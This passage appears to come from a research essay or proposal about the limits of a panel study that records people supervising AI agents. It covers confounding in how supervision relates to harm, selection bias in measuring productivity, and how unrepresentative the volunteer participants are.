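Even a well-run panel could not show whether closer supervision prevents harm. Suppose people watch an agent half the time when it changes a customer database and a twentieth of the time when it edits a web page, and database work goes wrong more often. The recordings would then link close watching with more harm, even if watching prevented many errors. Comparing similar tasks would reduce this bias but not remove it, because people also watch when they sense trouble that an annotator can't see. An experiment with planted mistakes, like the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, could vary supervision at random, but it would last hours instead of months.

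The panel could not measure how much agents raise productivity either, because people choose which tasks to hand over. The days without agents would help only for volunteers who agreed to them, and METR's experience suggests that the heaviest users would refuse. Sixty people whose employers allow recording cannot represent everyone who uses agents, and companies with the most sensitive work are the least likely to take part.
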